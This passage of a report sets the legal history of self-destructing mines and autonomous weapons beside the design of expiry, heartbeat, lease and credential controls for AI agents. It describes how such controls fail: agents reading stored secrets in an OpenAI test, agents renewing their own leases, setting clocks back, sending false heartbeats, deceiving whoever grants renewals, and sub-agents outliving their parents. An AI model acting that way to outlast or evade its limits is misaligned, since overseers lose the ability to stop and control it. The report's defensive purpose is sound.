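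Each trial must also trigger the expiry. Many agents will finish their task before their time runs out, just as most M85s exploded on landing, and those runs do not test the expiry. The developer should give the agent a task that it cannot finish in time and switch off any other mechanism that might stop it. Otherwise, a report of 10,000 successful runs could be based on only a few dozen real tests, as the Norwegian trial was.

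The developer should decide what counts as a failure before the trials begin. An agent's main process may stop on time but leave behind a running script or a credential that still works. These remnants are similar to an unarmed dud, since they may do nothing by themselves but could cause harm if another agent or an attacker uses them. The published failure rate should include all such cases, and the developer can report separately how many agents were still acting. Agents that stop too early should be counted separately, because the user loses work but the agent does not escape control.

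The developer should also publish the number of agents in use alongside the failure rate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. If an expiry had failed on 1 in 1,000 of them, dozens would have kept running. The developer also needs an independent record of every agent launched, because an agent missing from the records could run past its expiry and not be counted as a failure.

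## The legal dispute over self-destructing mines

Amended Protocol II of 1996 permits self-destructing anti-personnel mines that meet a performance standard, but the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids all anti-personnel mines, however soon they would destroy themselves. Disagreement about failure rates explains only part of this difference, because some objections to self-destructing mines would apply even if their timers never failed.

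### A standard and a ban

Many governments and campaigners thought Amended Protocol II was too weak, and within months of its adoption Canada invited them to negotiate a ban. They negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the protocol's parent treaty, because a single state can block a decision there. The resulting Mine Ban Treaty came into force in March 1999. Its members may never use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it. The treaty allows no reservations, so a state cannot join and keep an exception for itself.

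The Mine Ban Treaty covers any mine designed to be exploded by "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It leaves out "primarily", the word that had worried the ICRC in Amended Protocol II, and it does not mention timers. A mine's legality depends on who or what sets it off. A Claymore mine, which throws fragments in one direction, is lawful if a soldier fires it on command and unlawful if a tripwire does. Amended Protocol II limits how long a mine can remain active, whereas the Mine Ban Treaty bans mines designed to be set off by their victims, however briefly they remain active. The ban does not cover mines meant for vehicles.

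During the final negotiations in Oslo, the United States asked for exceptions, including one for the self-destructing anti-personnel mines that it scatters among anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from clearing them. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

More than 160 states have joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and the two Koreas stayed out. All of these except North Korea are parties to Amended Protocol II. The protocol's standard therefore applies to most of the largest mine powers, which were less willing to give up their mines than most states that joined the ban.

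### The five conditions in the Convention on Cluster Munitions

Governments faced a similar choice over cluster munitions. Britain and several other states wanted to exempt bomblets with self-destruct devices, and the M85 was the leading candidate until searchers in Lebanon found that about a tenth had failed. In May 2008 the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) agreed in Dublin on a treaty without such an exemption. It bans its members from using, producing, stockpiling or transferring cluster munitions.

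The Convention on Cluster Munitions does, however, exclude some weapons from its definition of a cluster munition. A weapon escapes the ban if it meets all five of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, the convention's term for bomblets and similar devices.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
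- Each submunition has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each submunition also has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The M85 meets none of the conditions. Each shell holds too many bomblets, and the bomblets are too light, cannot detect a target and have no electronics. Two European artillery shells, the German SMArt 155 and the Swedish-French BONUS, qualify. Each releases two submunitions that scan the ground for vehicles as they fall.

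The limit on the number of submunitions per shell addresses a weakness of percentage standards, which allow more duds from shells that carry more submunitions. A shell with two submunitions and a 10% failure rate would leave 0.2 duds on average, while a shell with 49 would leave about 0.5 even if it met a 1% limit. The conditions do not limit how many shells an army may fire, but each shell can do much less lasting harm.

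The five conditions include no failure rate either, which makes the exemption much easier to check than the mine standard. An inspector can count the submunitions, weigh them and look for the electronics without thousands of test firings. But a self-destruct mechanism with the right design would satisfy the convention even if it was badly made.

The convention does not apply to mines, so it does not cover a dispenser that scatters self-destructing anti-vehicle mines. The Mine Ban Treaty does not cover it either, so only the weak rule in Amended Protocol II applies.

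### Arguments about self-destructing mines

Supporters of self-destructing mines point out that an ordinary mine typically stays live for about 30 years and can kill people long after a war ends. Timers on American self-destructing mines run for at most 15 days. If most of the harm to civilians comes from mines that outlast the fighting, these mines should cause very little of that harm.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose an army lays 10,000 mines with 15-day timers that only just meet Amended Protocol II. A tenth of the timers fail, all 1,000 of those mines stay live until day 120, and 10 of them then last for the rest of the 30 years. Multiplying the number of live mines by the number of days gives a total in "mine-days":

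Mines with timers: (10,000 × 15) + (1,000 × 105) + (10 × 10,830) ≈ 363,000

Ordinary mines: 10,000 × 10,950 ≈ 110 million

The ordinary mines account for about 300 times as many mine-days, even though the calculation uses pessimistic assumptions about the timers. It treats all days as equally dangerous, but a day in the first two weeks may be much more dangerous than an average day in the following decades, because civilians may be fleeing across ground that nobody has marked or fenced. It also leaves out duds, which keep farmers off their land. Neither point comes close to cancelling the 300-fold difference for the people who live there after the war.

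Opponents reply that a live mine endangers soldiers and civilians alike, because it explodes when anyone puts enough weight on it or pulls its tripwire. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish between the two. A timer reduces the number of people who might come across the mine while it is live, but it doesn't protect a child who reaches it before the timer runs out, so the objection would hold even if every timer worked perfectly.

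Supporters answer that the soldiers who lay a mine make the distinction by choosing the time and place, as they do when they fire artillery. Amended Protocol II also requires them to record scattered mines and to warn civilians where circumstances permit. The comparison with artillery is reasonable for a mine with a four-hour timer but much weaker for one that lasts 15 days, because the soldiers have to predict who will walk through a field two weeks later. The Mine Ban Treaty treats both mines the same way, which makes the rule simple but ignores this difference.

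The two sides also disagree about reliability. When the Pentagon defended a new mine policy in January 2020, an official put the chance of an American mine remaining active after its set period at 6 in a million. Testers would need about 500,000 trials without a failure to support that figure directly with 95% confidence. The count of duds in Kuwait had already contradicted a much more modest claim about the timers alone.

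The evidence from Kuwait gives opponents good reason to distrust the advertised American failure rate. It is weaker evidence against the standard, which relies heavily on the mines' batteries running out. Opponents have not shown that most mines with broken timers stay dangerous for years.

The ICRC warned in 1996 that a safety feature could encourage armies to use more mines. On the calculation above, an army that switched from ordinary mines to timed ones would have to lay about 300 times as many to lose the whole benefit, which seems unlikely. But if the army would otherwise have laid no mines, every timed mine adds to the danger.

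Much of the dispute arises because supporters usually compare self-destructing mines with ordinary ones, while opponents compare them with no mines at all. The first comparison makes sense for an army that will use mines regardless of the law, but the second is better for a government deciding whether to give up mines altogether or supply them to somebody else.

Opponents add that compliance with an exemption is hard to verify. Under a total ban, a photograph of a newly laid anti-personnel mine is evidence of a violation, but if mines with timers are legal, an investigator who finds a live mine must also establish when soldiers laid it, whether they fenced the area and whether the mine has a timer. Even a failed timer is weak evidence of a violation, because the standard allows for some failures.

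The Mine Ban Treaty only partly solves the problem of verification, since it has no permanent inspectors. Members report on their stocks each year and can vote to send a fact-finding mission to a country they suspect of cheating. Both measures could miss secret stockpiles. Even so, a ban makes what investigators find much easier to judge.

The remaining argument for the standard is that mines are militarily useful. They can slow an attacker and cover ground that an army lacks the soldiers to hold, and a state that gives them up may face an enemy that has not. Opponents doubt that the benefit is large. The GAO's review of the 1991 Gulf War found no record that American mines had killed or injured Iraqi soldiers, destroyed their equipment or restricted their movements. Some American commanders had avoided using mines because they feared for their own troops' safety and mobility. But that war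 is a poor guide to a long defensive one, because the American forces were advancing quickly against a weaker army. Dense Russian minefields did much to stop Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive.

A ban also binds only the states that join it. The standard does too, but it requires less and has attracted the major mine powers. Supporters of the ban reply that it changed behaviour beyond its membership, because many states outside the treaty stopped exporting mines and most producers stopped making them. The United States, for example, never joined but produced no new anti-personnel mines for decades. That restraint depended on each president's policy, however, which changed repeatedly.

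### American policy since 2014

The United States decided in 2004 to give up mines without timers, and stopped using them after 2010. Since then, its administrations have mainly disagreed about where American forces may use "non-persistent" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves.

In 2014 the Obama administration restricted anti-personnel mines to the defence of South Korea. It also promised not to make or buy new ones, and to destroy stocks it did not need for Korea. The Trump administration cancelled this policy in January 2020. Commanders could then use non-persistent mines anywhere in the world in exceptional circumstances, if the mines would self-destruct within 30 days and had a self-deactivating backup. The Biden administration restored the limit to Korea in June 2022.

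In November 2024, however, the Biden administration agreed to send non-persistent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine to help it hold back Russian troops advancing on foot. Officials stressed that the mines would become inert within two weeks, and said Ukraine had promised not to use them where its own civilians lived.

The transfer somewhat supports the argument that safety features encourage use. The administration had a policy against exporting anti-personnel mines, but it justified an exception by citing these mines' short life. Ukraine was a member of the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids it to acquire such mines however long they last. But Ukraine already had vast minefields, so adding a few short-lived mines may have done little to increase the danger after the war.

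In December 2025 the Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reversed the 2022 policy. His memo lifted the geographical limits on mines and gave the Pentagon 90 days to write new rules. It was the fourth policy change in just over eleven years, counting Obama's. An AI developer could face the same problem if its agents' expiry dates depended on a voluntary company policy, because new managers could postpone the dates as easily as their predecessors had set them.

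### Withdrawals from the bans

On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It argued that it needed every available means of deterring Russia. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) reports that states and campaign groups discussed cluster munitions again in Laos in the autumn of 2026.

Five of Russia's neighbours also left the Mine Ban Treaty: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Their governments argued that Russia had never accepted the ban and that it would be too dangerous to fight under stricter rules than a likely attacker. Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay in the treaty.

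The treaty lets a member leave six months after giving notice, but a member that is at war when the six months end must wait until the war is over. The wartime rule is meant to stop governments from dropping the ban just when they most want mines. Because Ukraine was at war, it could not withdraw this way, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several members objected.

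These withdrawals show that countries may leave a ban when they feel threatened, but they are not an endorsement of self-destructing mines. All five countries that left remain parties to Amended Protocol II, which would allow Finland, for example, to lay mines without timers along its border if it fenced and monitored them. If Russian troops then overran the area, the mines could remain active after the war.

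Production is returning too. In 2025 officials in Lithuania and Finland expected their countries to start making anti-personnel mines in 2026, partly for Ukraine. Poland announced in December 2025 that it would make them for the first time since the Cold War.

Russia has used many types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine since 2022. One of the newer ones, the POM-3, detects footsteps through ground vibrations and has a self-destruct timer. The sensor makes a live POM-3 dangerous for deminers even to approach, so a timer is more useful on it than on a mine they can safely reach. However, people nearby depend on the timer working.

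### Time limits in the talks on autonomous weapons

Governments again face a choice between a standard and a ban, this time for weapons that pick their own targets. The CCW has held expert meetings on these weapons since 2014, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and its members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2016.

A mine is a very simple version of such a weapon, because it explodes in response to pressure or movement. The experts had more capable systems in mind, such as drones that search an area and attack vehicles. These drones can move and strike more than once, so a time limit alone would not contain them.

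GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, combined several limits to address this. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out on its own. They should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. Such a rule would matter for expiry because a deadline is not a real limit if the weapon can reset it. In reviewing an earlier draft, the campaign group Article 36 (2025) had already called limits on targets, duration, area and scale core elements of effective rules.

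Another clause in the December draft borrowed terms from the mine rules. Under it, states should make sure they can deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner and/or" fit it with a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. The "and/or" is a serious weakness, because a state could comply with only a remote kill switch, which an enemy could block by jamming the radio link. The 1980 mine protocol offered a similar choice, which governments removed for scattered anti-personnel mines in 1996. The draft also set no deadline or maximum failure rate, and did not require a backup.

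In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the July draft of the text for requiring states to test weapons in realistic and varied conditions, which the mine standard does not require. But the ICRC regretted that the draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers can be a lawful target, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time an autonomous weapon strikes.

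The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This is almost exactly how the Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine, and the reasoning is similar. The ICRC thought that in almost any realistic battle such weapons would pose a serious risk to civilians, or to soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender. A time limit would reduce how often the weapons encountered these people but would not help a weapon recognise a surrender. The July draft contained no ban of this kind, so it was closer to Amended Protocol II than to the Mine Ban Treaty.

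The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without a human operator's intervention. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript of that day's meeting, the chair explained that this description depends on what a system can do. The group had considered but not adopted wording based on a system's intended purpose or primary function. Basing the description on capability avoids the kind of loophole that the ICRC saw in the word "primarily".

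The description may be harder to apply to networks. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third device may attack, and that these roles can change during an operation. It may then be impossible to determine in advance which components make up the weapon. Unlike a mine, which is a single object, a network would not be stopped by a timer in one drone if it could assign the same target to another drone.

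The agreement was still open to different readings. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and did not require constant human control. It also said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticised the report for not fully reflecting the talks' progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding treaty.

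That decision fell to the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Because the conference decides by consensus, either country could block a mandate for a treaty.

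*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal became weaker during the last night. At around 2:00 it still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 it called on them to "elaborate" an instrument and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. Løvold openly criticizes the outcome, but the change of wording supports the criticism. An instrument without prohibitions or restrictions could recommend time limits, but states would be free to ignore them.

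The conference gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument and left open whether it would be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The praise is partly fair because the CCW had discussed the subject for over a decade without agreeing to write any instrument. But the experts must still work by consensus, so the United States and Russia keep their veto.

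Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and for cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties were much stricter than the CCW could have produced, but the United States and Russia joined neither.

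## Heartbeats, leases and expiry dates

A self-destructing mine has a single main timer, and nobody can extend it once the mine has armed. An AI agent usually has some connection to other computers, so its overseer can also choose a timer that restarts whenever a signal arrives. Engineers have used such timers for decades to handle computers that crash or drop off a network.

### Three kinds of timer

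A heartbeat is a signal that an agent sends at regular intervals. A monitor on another computer restarts a countdown each time a heartbeat arrives. If the countdown reaches zero, the monitor treats the silence as a sign of failure and responds, for example by alerting staff or ordering the agent to stop.

A heartbeat lets a monitor detect a loss of contact with an agent but gives it no way to stop the agent. If a network failure separates the agent from its monitor, an order to stop would have to cross the same broken link. The monitor also can't tell whether the agent has crashed or is still working out of reach. An overseer can avoid this by sending the heartbeat to the agent instead, and having the agent stop when the heartbeat no longer arrives. This resembles the dead man's handle on a train, but it relies on the agent's own machine to keep time and stop the agent.

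A lease is permission to act that lasts a fixed time and lapses unless the overseer renews it. For example, an overseer might grant an agent access to a database for ten minutes at a time. The database checks the lease before carrying out each request. If the network connection between the agent and the overseer fails, no renewal arrives, and the database starts refusing requests when the lease runs out, even if nobody has noticed the failure. It is safest for the database to time the lease, because the agent then can't extend its access by ignoring its own clock.

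A fixed expiry date is a lease that cannot be renewed. The overseer sets the date at the start, and the agent stops then whether or not anyone can still reach it. The drawback is that a fixed date also stops an agent that is working well under close supervision.

| Timer | What triggers it | Who usually holds the clock | If the network splits | If the owner forgets the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
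| Heartbeat | Silence from the agent | The monitor | The monitor notices, but its order to stop may not arrive | The agent runs on while its signals continue |
| Lease | A missing renewal | The service that checks the lease | The agent loses access when the lease runs out | The agent runs on if a program renews the lease |
| Fixed expiry | The set date | Whichever machine enforces the date | The agent stops on the date | The agent stops on the date |

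### How long to wait for a missing heartbeat

Suppose an agent sends a heartbeat at intervals of *T*, the network loses each one with probability *p*, and the monitor raises an alarm after *k* misses in a row. If the losses are independent:

Time to detect a failure ≈ *k* × *T*

Probability of losing *k* signals in a row = *p*^*k*

Waiting for more missed signals before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but gives a runaway agent more time. With one signal a minute, a 1% loss rate and an alarm after three misses, detection takes about three minutes, and the chance of losing three signals in a row is 1 in a million. A year has 525,600 minutes, so one healthy agent would set off a false alarm about once every two years. A fleet of 1,000 would set off about 526 a year, or ten a week. Waiting for a fourth miss would cut that to about five a year, while acting after two would raise it to 144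 a day.

The formula doesn't hold when losses come in clusters, as they usually do. A link that loses 1% of its signals loses about 5,256 a year. If those losses came in five-minute outages, they would trigger about 1,050 alarms, but a single outage of about three and a half days would trigger only one. The average loss rate is the same in both cases, so an operator should choose *k* based on how long past outages lasted.

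Clustering is worse for a fleet, because agents often share a router or a monitor. If that shared part fails for three minutes, all 1,000 agents appear to go silent at once, which independent losses would practically never cause. A monitor that stops silent agents would then stop the whole fleet.

These alarms are only partly false, because even though the agent may be healthy during an outage, its overseer may be unable to reach it. Someone who wants to repair broken agents should ignore short outages, but someone worried about losing control should take them more seriously.

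*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a common standard for agents' heartbeats. Each agent declares an interval of between 1 and 300 seconds, and a server marks it "unreachable" after 2.5 intervals without a message. This tolerates one lost heartbeat and a short delay to the next. Operators can change the multiplier but cannot set it below 2. With the default multiplier, an agent with a ten-second interval is marked unreachable after 25 seconds, and one with a 300-second interval after twelve and a half minutes.

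If each message had an independent 1% chance of being lost, the agent with the ten-second interval would cause about 315 false alarms a year. That is tolerable in this proposal because an alarm only changes the agent's status and notifies observers, and the agent's next message restores the status. The same rule would be far too sensitive if it shut the agent down. The server may also treat an agent as offline and discard its live state after a period of silence, for which 24 hours is recommended, so an agent could disappear from the dashboard while still running out of reach.

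A steady heartbeat proves little about an agent's behaviour. An agent's main program can get stuck while another part keeps sending heartbeats, so the proposal recommends sending them from the main program and includes an optional counter that rises with each step of work. These measures help detect stuck agents, but Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised agent can send valid heartbeats and false reports indefinitely.

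The paper has a better idea for when the monitoring itself fails. If an agent that monitors others goes silent, a coordinator could restrict the monitored agents until monitoring resumes. This is fail-safe because losing oversight reduces what the agents are allowed to do.

### What a lease guarantees

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the lease for workstations that kept local copies of files from a central server. These copies went out of date when somebody changed the original. The server could require approval from every workstation before each change, but a single crashed workstation would then block the change for ever.

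With a lease, a workstation may use its copy of a file for, say, ten seconds without checking with the server. During that time, the server changes the file only if the workstation approves. If the workstation does not answer, the server waits until the lease runs out and then makes the change, so it can regain control without reaching the workstation.

emptysqua.re's *Leases*, a review of the paper, treats it as the apparent origin of timed leases in computer networks. Gray and Cheriton themselves mention earlier relatives, including the internet's Domain Name System, in which copied data expires after a set time.

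Leases work even if the server crashes and loses its record of which ones it has granted. It only needs to have stored the length of the longest lease and to wait that long before changing anything. This is especially useful for forgotten AI agents, such as the model checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked in July 2026. An overseer who had lost track of some agents could stop all renewals, wait for the longest lease to run out and know that every agent had lost its permission.

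For an AI agent, the same reasoning limits how long it can act after its last renewal:

Time out of control ≤ lease length + clock error + time to finish actions already in flight

Suppose an overseer renews a ten-minute lease and loses contact a moment later. If the clock that times the lease can be 5 seconds slow and the agent's longest action takes 2 minutes, the agent stops acting within 12 minutes and 5 seconds of the renewal. If the agent starts misbehaving on Monday and the overseer keeps renewing its lease until Friday, that limit runs from the last renewal on Friday.

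The time for actions in flight can be the largest of the three terms. A database that checks permission only when a connection opens may let the agent keep using that connection long after the lease has lapsed, so services should check the lease before every action. Some actions also cannot be recalled, so their effects can outlast the lease. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) warns that an agent may have unfinished requests or delegated credentials when it stops, and recommends recording a plan to repair the effects of any request that cannot be cancelled. The system in *L3M* (2026) can restore files that an agent changed but cannot undo a web request.

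Short leases add little network traffic. In Gray and Cheriton's measurements of file traffic, a ten-second lease required about a tenth as many checking messages as checking at every use. Total traffic to the server was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never ended. These figures come from a single workstation in the 1980s, but they suggest that a short lease provides most of the savings of a long one.

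The real cost of a short lease is that any outage longer than the lease stops the agent's work. A lease can also be too short to use at all. Gray and Cheriton subtract the delay in receiving the lease and an allowance for clock error from the time its holder can count on:

Usable time = max(0, lease length − message delay − clock allowance)

An agent on a very slow link would therefore need a longer lease, and its overseer would have to accept a longer period without control over it.

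### Leases in a smart home

*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies leases to AI agents that run a smart home. A root agent receives the user's request and passes tasks to manager agents, which control lights, speakers and other devices. Managers have no standing permission to change anything. For each change, the root agent issues a short-lived lease that names the manager, the device, the permitted operation and its limits, and an expiry time. The lease also identifies the version of the home's recorded state that the decision was based on. A simple program checks the commands sent to each device and rejects any whose lease is missing, has expired, doesn't cover the command or is tied to an outdated state.

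The managers also send heartbeats, and the root agent marks a manager as unresponsive after two missed intervals (60 seconds by default). The Agent Status Protocol has a similar 2.5-interval rule, but a silent agent keeps all its permissions unless someone intervenes. In HearthNet, a manager that loses contact with the root agent soon has no valid lease, so the devices refuse its commands. This makes HearthNet the safer design for an agent that might be cut off while it can still reach the devices it controls.

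In one demonstration, the researchers restarted a manager, which then tried to repeat an earlier command with its old lease, and the root agent rejected the command. The system rejected expired or invalid leases in all five trials and made no false rejections. Checking a lease usually took less than a hundredth of a millisecond. However, five successful trials are only enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 45%.

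In their tests, Zhan and colleagues also allowed for agents crashing but left compromised agents out of scope. The root agent that issues the leases is itself built on a language model. The devices' checks would stop a manager without a lease, but they would not help if the root agent had been tricked into granting one.

### When clocks are wrong

A lease depends on clocks, and some clock errors matter more than others. In Gray and Cheriton's system, a fast server clock or a slow workstation clock is dangerous because the lease expires by the server's clock while the workstation is still using it. The opposite errors only make the workstation stop early and ask for a new lease.

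A server can grant a lease as a duration, such as "ten seconds from now", which works as long as each clock runs at roughly the right speed, even if the clocks disagree on the date. A timer that relies on the calendar date is much more fragile, because a clock can run at the right speed and still be set to the wrong month.

The Code Red worm of 2001 had a timer of this kind. It attacked web servers running Microsoft's software, and each copy checked the date on the machine it had infected. From the 1st to the 19th of the month it looked for new servers to infect. From the 20th to the 28th it attacked the White House website, and after that it lay dormant.

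*Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002), a study from the internet research group CAIDA, counted more than 359,000 infected addresses in less than 14 hours on 19 July. Most of them stopped trying to infect others in the last hour before the date changed at midnight UTC. An earlier CAIDA analysis, *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001), concluded that more machines would have been infected without this cutoff. The timer therefore worked on most machines, although it was presumably not intended as a safety measure.

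On 1 August the worm spread again, and by midnight CAIDA had counted about 275,000 infected addresses. Its study does not explain where the new outbreak started. The usual explanation is that some machines had the wrong date and had never stopped spreading the worm. CERT/CC (2001), an American computer security centre, expected a new outbreak because some clocks were set wrongly. The security website GRC gave the same explanation and pointed out that one such server was enough to keep the worm alive. It added that nobody could shut the worm down remotely, because the copies took no commands.

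Predictions differed before the worm's restart. In NANOG's *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm* (2001), a discussion among network operators, claffy predicted 100,000 to 300,000 infected machines within hours of the restart. Another participant passed on a report that existing copies would sleep until somebody rebooted the machine, which would erase them.

The early infection counts support the explanation about clocks. IT World Canada reported 76 infected systems in the first hour of 1 August, 157 in the second, 1,591 in the sixth and 13,487 in the tenth. If all the dormant copies had reactivated at midnight, the count should have started in the tens of thousands. A slow start followed by rapid growth is consistent with the worm spreading from a small number of machines that had stayed active. It is also consistent with somebody releasing the worm again, so the evidence is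 good but not conclusive.

Even a small share of wrong clocks would have been enough to keep the worm spreading after the cutoff. A random date has about a 60% chance of falling between the 1st and the 19th, when the worm spread. If only 1 in 1,000 of the infected machines had a random date, more than 200 would have gone on spreading it. Unlike a mine whose timer fails, which stays where it is, each of these machines could infect thousands of others once the next month began.

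CERT/CC noted that analysts disagreed about what dormant copies would do when the month changed, and GRC read the code as permanently shutting down every copy from the 28th. But the worm's date check let new copies spread from the 1st of any month, so a few machines that had missed the cutoff could restart the outbreak even if all the others stayed dormant. An AI agent's expiry should therefore be final, measure elapsed time where possible, and run on a clock that the agent cannot change, since an agent with administrator rights could set its own machine's date back. According to GRC, the worm's code also contained a switch that could disable the permanent shutdown if a single byte were changed. An expiry inside an agent's own program could have the same weakness.

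### Expiring credentials

The most practical lease for an AI agent is a short-lived credential, a digital key that a service stops accepting after a set time. Many online services already use credentials that last an hour or less. The expiry works without the agent's cooperation because the service checks it against its own clock.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes attaching an expiry to every permission an agent has. The main benefit it describes is protection against theft. An attacker who takes over an agent can use only the permissions that have not yet expired, and only until each one does. This is a good reason to make dangerous permissions expire soonest, but the protection assumes that the attacker cannot obtain new ones.

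Short-lived credentials are awkward for an agent that does the same job every night while its owner sleeps. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a framework that combines a lease with a fixed expiry date. The owner signs a "standing delegation", which sets the agent's maximum powers, its schedule and the delegation's expiry date. Before each run, the system uses the delegation to create a short-lived credential for that run only, with narrower powers and the owner's latest rules attached. The delegation alone does not authorize the agent to act.

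Suppose the standing delegation lasts 90 days and each nightly credential lasts 30 minutes. If the owner cancels the delegation, the agent gets no new credentials, and any current one expires within 30 minutes. But if the owner dies on day 3, the agent keeps working every night for another 87 days. The short credential lifetime limits the damage only if someone intervenes. Otherwise, the only limit is the delegation's hard end date, so the owner should base that date on how long the agent could safely run if forgotten.

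The hard end date makes AgentBound better than a credential that a program renews forever. Its effectiveness is unproven, because Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark but have not yet reported results. They also assume that the agent cannot bypass the system that checks its actions and that nobody has stolen the keys used to sign the delegations.

### Agents that renew their own permission

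A lease is useless if the agent can renew it without anyone's approval. This can happen by accident if, for example, a company gives an agent credentials that last ten minutes but stores the long-lived key that creates them on the same machine. An agent that can read the key can issue itself new credentials indefinitely. The danger is realistic, since the agents in OpenAI's test read hundreds of stored secrets on the company's network.

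The overseer should therefore keep the power to renew on a separate system that the agent cannot access. HearthNet does this for its managers by letting only the root agent issue leases. An agent might still persuade or deceive whoever grants the renewal, but it could not grant the renewal itself.

### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

Many agents can start other agents and give them part of a task. If the parent stops, these sub-agents may carry on without anyone knowing about them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, recommends that a parent tell its sub-agents to stop when it shuts down. It also recommends caps on the number of sub-agents and their use of resources, and a "time-bounded agent lifespan" that shuts down any sub-agent the instruction doesn't reach.

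In the *L3M* system, retiring an agent also retires all its descendants, starting with the most distant, and deletes their permissions. Because children stop before their parents, an interrupted shutdown leaves no agent running without its parent. But this works only if the system has a complete record of the descendants and can reach all of them. A parent that crashes may never send the shutdown order, so a limited lifespan is the more dependable safeguard.

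*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* requires that a sub-agent's permission last no longer than its parent's. The rule must ensure that the sub-agent's permission ends no later than its parent's. If it limited only the duration, a parent with a one-hour permission could start a sub-agent in the 59th minute and give it a full hour, and the sub-agent could do the same for a sub-agent of its own. The chain could continue forever without breaking the rule.

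### What a renewal shows about human attention

A program can renew an agent's lease every ten minutes for years after the last person stopped looking at the agent. Each renewal shows that a computer is running and the network works, but not that anyone still wants the agent or knows what it is doing. Automatically renewed leases therefore protect well against broken links but poorly against overseers who have forgotten the agent or have not noticed a problem.

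Requiring a person to approve every renewal is impractical with short leases. A fleet of 1,000 agents with one-hour leases would need 24,000 approvals a day. At one minute each, that is 400 hours of work, or eight-hour days for 50 people. With weekly approval, the same fleet would need about 143 approvals a day, which one person could complete in under two and a half hours.

This suggests using two leases at once. A program could renew a short lease every few minutes, so that the agent would stop soon after a link broke, and a person would have to renew a longer one every week. The program should be able to renew the short lease only while the weekly one is in force. A hard end date would still be useful in case the person approved every renewal out of habit.

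That habit is likely to form. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated requests tire reviewers until they approve by reflex, and that people come to trust automated systems too much to notice the systems' mistakes. They recommend limiting each reviewer's workload and slipping known errors into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. An overseer could test renewals the same way, by adding requests from agents that have plainly finished their work or exceeded their instructions and counting how many the reviewers renew.

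## Limits on what an agent may do while out of contact

An expiry limits how long an agent can act, but a fast agent can do a lot of damage in a short time. In OpenAI's test, agents read 956 stored secrets in five and a half hours. At that rate, they could read nearly 700 during a four-hour lease. Closer supervision only partly solves this because, as Dykstra (2026) points out in *Accountable partial understanding*, organisations built their sign-offs and audits around the pace of human work, and agents produce more than these checks can handle. The overseer therefore also has to limit in advance what the agent can do.

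### How much harm fits into a lease

The harm an agent can do before it expires depends on its speed as well as its time:

Harm ≤ the smaller of (harm per action × actions per hour × hours until expiry) and (hard cap)

A hard cap is a total that the agent cannot exceed, however many actions it takes.

Suppose an agent may spend $200 per action, takes 30 actions an hour and has a four-hour lease. If it goes wrong just after its last renewal, it can spend 200 × 30 × 4 = $24,000 before the lease expires. An agent 100 times as fast would need a lease of 2.4 minutes to keep the loss that low, and ordinary network outages would keep stopping it. If total spending is capped at $5,000, the original agent reaches the cap after 25 payments, or 50 minutes. A faster agent would reach it sooner but could not spend more.

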